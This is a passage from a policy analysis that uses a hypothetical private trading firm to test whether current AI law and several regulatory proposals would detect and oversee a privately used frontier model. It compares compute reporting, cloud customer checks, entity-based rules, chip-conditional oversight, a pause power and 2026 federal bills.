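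That is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about nine days and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP after 86 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $173 million. Larkfield then keeps 1,000 of the chips and uses the model to trade on financial markets with its own money. It doesn't sell the model, publish it or announce that it exists.

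### What an authority would learn in December 2026

Under current law, Larkfield could do all this without telling any authority. Its provider would check the sanctions list and make sure Larkfield could pay. The billing records would show 40,000 chips running for 90 days, but the provider would have no duty to pass them on.

The EU's AI Act probably doesn't apply, because Larkfield never places the model on the European market and its trading provides no service to anyone else. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to large developers. The White House Accord covers companies that volunteered. The export rules don't apply to the rental because the chips stay in the United States.

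California's SB 53 applies once the run passes 10^26 FLOP. But Larkfield's revenue is too small for the strictest duties, and it would have to publish a report only if it released the model. The remaining duty is to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Unless an employee alerted officials earlier, the state might first hear of Larkfield after its model had hurt someone.

The federal government recently showed that it can stop a model without an AI statute. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department used export-control law in June to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to give early access to GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. The government has since eased both restrictions.

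This power would be harder to use against Larkfield. Officials knew about Anthropic's models because Anthropic was selling them, and a company that uses its model only at home can argue that it exports nothing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, calls the administration's wider AI framework a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so a company like Larkfield couldn't check whether the framework covered its model.

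### Customer checks, developers' reports and registers

Under Egan and Heim's customer checks, the provider would learn who owns Larkfield before the rental starts. It would report Larkfield only if something looked high-risk, so the government would probably still know nothing.

The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 would have done better, because Larkfield would have had to declare any planned run above 10^26 FLOP in a quarterly report. The separate duty to report clusters would not have applied, because Larkfield's cluster has only two-fifths of the threshold speed. Reporting would therefore have depended on Larkfield's own forecast of the run. Larkfield could have avoided reporting by planning to stop five days early, which would have kept the run below 10^26 FLOP.

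An authority would learn from a register of clusters that the provider has a site with at least 40,000 chips. The register would not include Larkfield's name or what the chips were being used for.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law apply to companies based on what they spend rather than how they trained a particular model. (Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.) The paper uses drug makers and banks as comparisons. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

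Part of their argument is that training compute has become a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly used much less than 10^26 FLOP but beat many frontier models at coding. Legislators also have to decide whether to count repeated work twice, since training runs often fail partway and restart from a checkpoint. Suppose 5% of Larkfield's computing was repeated work. If the law excludes it, the total falls to 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP and Larkfield is no longer a frontier developer.

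The same problem arises with computing used to generate synthetic training data, and with models that keep learning while people use them. If states answer these questions differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

They also point to risks that no rule about models would address. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both. Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone, for example if one is a capable agent and the other can supply information about pathogens.

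The proposal's sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion on general AI research and development last year, or planning to this year. Larkfield is well below that threshold. Even if it trained a model of this size every quarter, it would spend only about $690 million a year on the chips. The trigger would therefore catch companies that officials already know about but miss Larkfield.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a hybrid, which would cover the whole company once it had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or $100 million of compute. Larkfield would pass the $100 million threshold after 52 days. As worded, the hybrid covers a developer that *has trained* such a model, so the duties might begin only when training ends. Extending the wording to planned training runs would fix this.

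Once covered, Larkfield would answer for everything it does, including the trading. It might have to disclose at regular intervals any major new abilities it had found, which avoids arguments about whether an updated model is "new". Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose the duties, which could range from disclosure, through a chief risk officer and outside safety auditors, to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. The duties chosen would determine whether an authority could check Larkfield's statements or stop its work.

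A company could try to escape a spending trigger by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for OpenAI but much less so for a company that nobody is watching.

They take more seriously the objection that rules for the largest developers won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer, but recommend investing heavily in the defences of critical infrastructure. They would be cautious about triggers based on dangerous abilities themselves, because these would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

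### Making chips conditional on oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let companies accumulate the chips needed for frontier training only if they accept oversight. The national rules would grow stricter in stages:

- **Before training**, the developer notifies the government. Later it would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it might need approval.
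- **During training**, it protects the weights to a set standard, and auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. They could inspect the sites and halt runs that break the rules.
- **Before release**, independent testers examine the model, and a regulator may require changes or refuse permission.

An authority would learn about Larkfield before training began, earlier than under most of the other proposals. But Larkfield rents its chips, so the condition has to apply to the provider too. For example, the provider could refuse to rent a customer more than a set number of chips without proof that the customer had notified the government.

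Belfield mentions a technique for catching companies that lie, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation. But a chip running a chatbot is busy too, so the auditor would first need to know which chips were supposed to be free.

Two features of the plan could let Larkfield avoid oversight. First, Belfield wants the threshold of 10^26 FLOP to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. If it had risen to half the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, Larkfield would be exempt. Second, the last stage applies to deployment, so the law would have to state that deployment includes a company's private use of its own model. Approval before training doesn't solve this problem, because there is no model to test at that point.

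An International AI Agency would monitor national rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry and a unique identifier for each chip, and add random audits later. Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models in secure facilities.

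None of this would tell American officials more about Larkfield while it stays at home. It would matter if Larkfield moved the job to a country with no rules, because that country would have trouble getting 40,000 chips. Belfield argues that this is more practical than nuclear controls because there are fewer suppliers. Each kind of item that the nuclear exporters' group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Belfield still expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. He also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if it didn't.

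### Regulating clouds as utilities

Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a legislative blueprint from Vanderbilt University, treats cloud computing more like a railway or a power company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the market, and they also compete with, invest in and buy from their own customers. The blueprint contains six measures:

- separating the companies that rent out computing from those that make AI models and applications, as a law of 1906 separated railways from coal mines
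- requiring providers to treat similar customers alike in access, price and quality
- making it free and practical for customers to move their data and work elsewhere
- designating cloud computing as critical infrastructure
- limiting ownership by foreign adversaries
- checking the identity of foreign customers.

Larkfield would go unnoticed under these measures. Ramzanali wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department to finish its 2024 rule on foreign cloud customers, but without the duty to report those customers' large training runs. Critics had argued that this duty was hard to administer and didn't reflect proven risks. The rule's identity checks wouldn't apply to Larkfield either, because it is American. The blueprint also leaves out companies that use only their own machines.

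Equal treatment could even make a provider less willing to refuse Larkfield, because the provider would have to serve customers who want "lawful and reasonable use", and training a large model is lawful. A safety law passed alongside the blueprint should therefore state that a provider doesn't discriminate when it follows an official order or refuses a customer who won't complete a required check.

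The blueprint is meant to improve competition and resilience, so this doesn't mean it fails at its purpose. Separation would also help oversight indirectly. If Larkfield's provider had no AI laboratory of its own, it would have less reason to exploit what it learned from Larkfield's usage data or to cut off a competitor. But separation is a very large intervention if the only aim is to remove a conflict of interest. Amazon, for example, would have to sell its cloud business, and the two companies couldn't share staff or directors.

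### Microsoft's pause power

In December 2026 Microsoft asked Congress for explicit authority to "halt and delay the release of a model that is deemed too dangerous", as KBY Technologies quotes it. Brad Smith wants the law passed in the first half of 2027. Under Microsoft's proposal, the government would have to test models at the "true frontier" before release. It could then respond in steps, starting with demands for information, more testing or better safeguards. If necessary, it could go on to restrict a company's access to compute or put a capability under stronger public control.

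Constantin names some activities that would be off limits to private companies from the start, such as developing AI designed to break encryption, or AI that builds ever more capable successors with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight. Smith has also suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the largest amounts of compute might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company like Microsoft.

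Larkfield's provider would have to identify it if 40,000 H100s count as "frontier-scale compute". But Larkfield has done nothing suspicious, so the provider wouldn't necessarily report it. The government wouldn't test the model before release because Larkfield never releases it. Even if it did, a model with a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute might not be at the true frontier, and nobody has yet defined where that frontier begins. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, wants the US government to define the "safe frontier" (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*).

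The graduated powers could in principle apply to Larkfield, because Microsoft's proposal covers dangerous "activities" as well as releases, but officials would still need to find out about the activity. Microsoft also proposes compulsory reports of critical incidents, reportedly within 72 hours of confirmation, so an authority might hear of an accident sooner than under California's 15-day rule. A law could close most of the gap by requiring the test before a company first puts a model to work, even if nobody outside the company can use it.

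### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. One measure would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thinks that the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

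The most detailed draft is the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan presented in June. The 269-page bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and an AI safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

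This draft could leave Larkfield less supervised than it is now. If the audits covered only the leading laboratories and the suspension included SB 53, Larkfield would no longer have to report incidents to California, which is its only current obligation. Any federal law that replaces state laws should at least keep the state requirements for companies it doesn't cover.

Senate negotiators have worked on a different text that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care would give Larkfield a reason to be careful even if no official had heard of it. But a court would normally apply that duty after something had gone wrong, and the government could block only the models it knew about.

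OpenAI has proposed a third approach, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the main state laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then override the states' own versions. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models. Copying SB 53 would preserve Larkfield's duty to report incidents, but also its exemptions.

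Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. KBY Technologies cites a Financial Times report that the Trump administration would probably veto bipartisan AI bills.

### The proposals side by side

The answers in the table are for Larkfield. Several proposals would do much better for OpenAI or Google.

| Proposal | Does an authority know who is active? | Receive information? | Have means to check it? | Have power to require changes? | Have power to stop the activity? | Cost | Legal authority needed | Technical readiness | Main weakness |
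|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of December 2026 | No | After a serious incident | No | No | Doubtful | None added | None | In use | The first news may be an accident |
| Customer checks (Egan and Heim) | Only if the customer looks high-risk | Only if high-risk | No | No | Partly: provider cuts off customers who refuse checks | About $100,000 per large customer | New statute for domestic customers | Ready | A customer with clean papers goes unreported |
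| Developers' quarterly reports (US proposal, 2024) | Yes, if it reports | Yes, before training | Partly: the statute allows inspections | No | No | About 330 hours a year per company | Defense Production Act, if in force, or new statute | Ready | A company can stay silent or stop just short |
| Register of clusters | Provider only | Sites and capacity | Partly | No | No | Low for large sites | New statute | Ready for large sites | Doesn't identify customers |
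| Company-based rules, $1 billion trigger | No | No | No | No | No | Depends on duties | New statute | Ready | Misses companies that spend less |
| Company-based rules, 10^26 FLOP or $100 million | Yes, perhaps after training | Yes | Depends on duties | Depends on duties | Depends on duties | Depends on duties | New statute | Ready | Needs a definition of training compute |
| Chips conditional on oversight | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for training | High, mainly from delays | New statute, and treaties abroad | Notices ready; chip puzzles need research | Rising threshold may exempt it |
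| Clouds as utilities | No | No | No | No | No | Very high for the largest clouds | New statute | Ready | Checks cover foreign customers only |
| Testing and a pause power (Microsoft) | Only if suspicious | Only if suspicious, or after an incident | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | New public testing capacity | New statute | Checks ready; tests still developing | Private use is not a release |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Two audits a year per laboratory | New statute | Few settled audit standards | Could remove California's duty |
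| Senate draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly: duty of care | Perhaps | Unclear | New statute | Power ready; tests still developing | Officials must first find the model |

### Combinations that cover the case

Congress could pass company-based rules with the $1 billion trigger, regulate clouds as utilities and adopt Microsoft's plan, and still not learn about Larkfield. The three proposals would apply only to large companies, foreign customers, suspicious behaviour or public releases, and Larkfield involves none of these.

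A smaller set of duties would cover it:

1. Before the rental starts, the provider identifies Larkfield and tells the authority that a customer has booked enough compute to pass 10^25 FLOP.
2. Before training starts, Larkfield files its own notice describing the run.
3. During training, the provider keeps a running total, which the authority can compare with Larkfield's notice.
4. Before Larkfield starts trading with the model, the authority may test it, order changes or pause its use.

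Both notices are useful because they come from companies with different interests. If the provider reports a customer that has reported nothing, the authority knows where to send its inspectors. The provider's notice fills the gap in Egan and Heim's scheme. Larkfield's notice could be based on the 2024 Commerce proposal or the first stage of Belfield's plan. The last step extends Microsoft's pause power to private use and adds the EU's right to examine a model.

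Some of the proposals overlap. The Commerce proposal, Belfield's advance notice and registration under the hybrid company trigger would all produce much the same statement from the developer, so one is enough. Microsoft's power to halt a release and the Senate's power to block a model would serve the same purpose. Ramzanali's customer checks are the Commerce Department's 2024 checks without the reports on training. The Great American AI Act would send auditors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have already agreed under the White House Accord to hire their own. Congress could replace both arrangements with one audit accountable to a public authority.

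Changing one fact about Larkfield shows where the smaller set would still fail:

- **It stops training five days early.** Every duty that starts at 10^26 FLOP disappears, but the provider's notice at 10^25 remains.
- **It splits the work equally among three providers.** Each contract is still large enough to trigger the provider's notice at 10^25.
- **It owns the chips.** No provider exists to report it, so the authority needs a register of clusters as well.
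- **It adapts somebody else's open-weight model with 10^24 FLOP.** None of the notices applies. Only duties tied to how people run models, or better defences against misuse, would help.

### The case for doing less

Larkfield hasn't harmed anyone, and existing law covers much of what could go wrong. Market manipulation and hacking are illegal whether a person or a program does them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American common law also imposes a general duty of reasonable care, so victims could sue. These laws leave companies free to experiment and don't require legislators to guess which models will be dangerous.

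But liability deters a company only up to what it can lose, and a company that has just spent most of its money on a $173 million training run may have little left to compensate victims. Prosecutors and plaintiffs also generally need some sign of harm before they investigate. Existing law therefore deals reasonably well with bad trades but poorly with a model that could help make a weapon.

Legislators could instead regulate only particular uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this can produce more bureaucracy, citing HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025. It required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services, but exempted firms that the government classes as small. Read literally, it could have required a larger business to write an assessment because a social network's algorithm decided who saw its job advertisement. Requiring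 two notices about a very large training run would affect far fewer companies.

**Small firms** are a more serious concern, because Larkfield is one. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a high spending trigger, partly to protect start-ups and partly because the government has few experts available. An identity check or a notice would add almost nothing to Larkfield's bill, but keeping its 40,000 chips idle during a 30-day approval review would lose it about $58 million, a third of the cost of the run. An authority that requires approval would need to finish its review before the rental begins, or let training start if it misses a deadline.

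The risk of abuse of power is the best argument against letting officials stop a model. An administration could delay a critic's product, or approve a favoured company's model quickly while its competitor waits. Smith accepts that an agency might also lack skilled staff, move slowly or fall under the influence of the companies it oversees, and wants more public investment, objective regulators and review by the courts.

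The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened both sides of this argument. Officials imposed them by using a broad old law against particular companies, without publishing criteria. The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026) reports that Smith thought Washington was right to act on the security concern about Fable 5 but complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". A statute could limit officials more than current practice does if it defined the grounds for a pause and replaced the informal pressure, but it would expand their power if it merely added to the powers they already use.

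In Larkfield's case, Congress could let officials pause use of the model for 14 days on written evidence of a serious danger, and require a judge's approval for a longer pause. The 1,000 idle chips would cost Larkfield about $670,000 over those two weeks, plus any lost trading profit. The government could reimburse Larkfield if the evidence turned out to be wrong.
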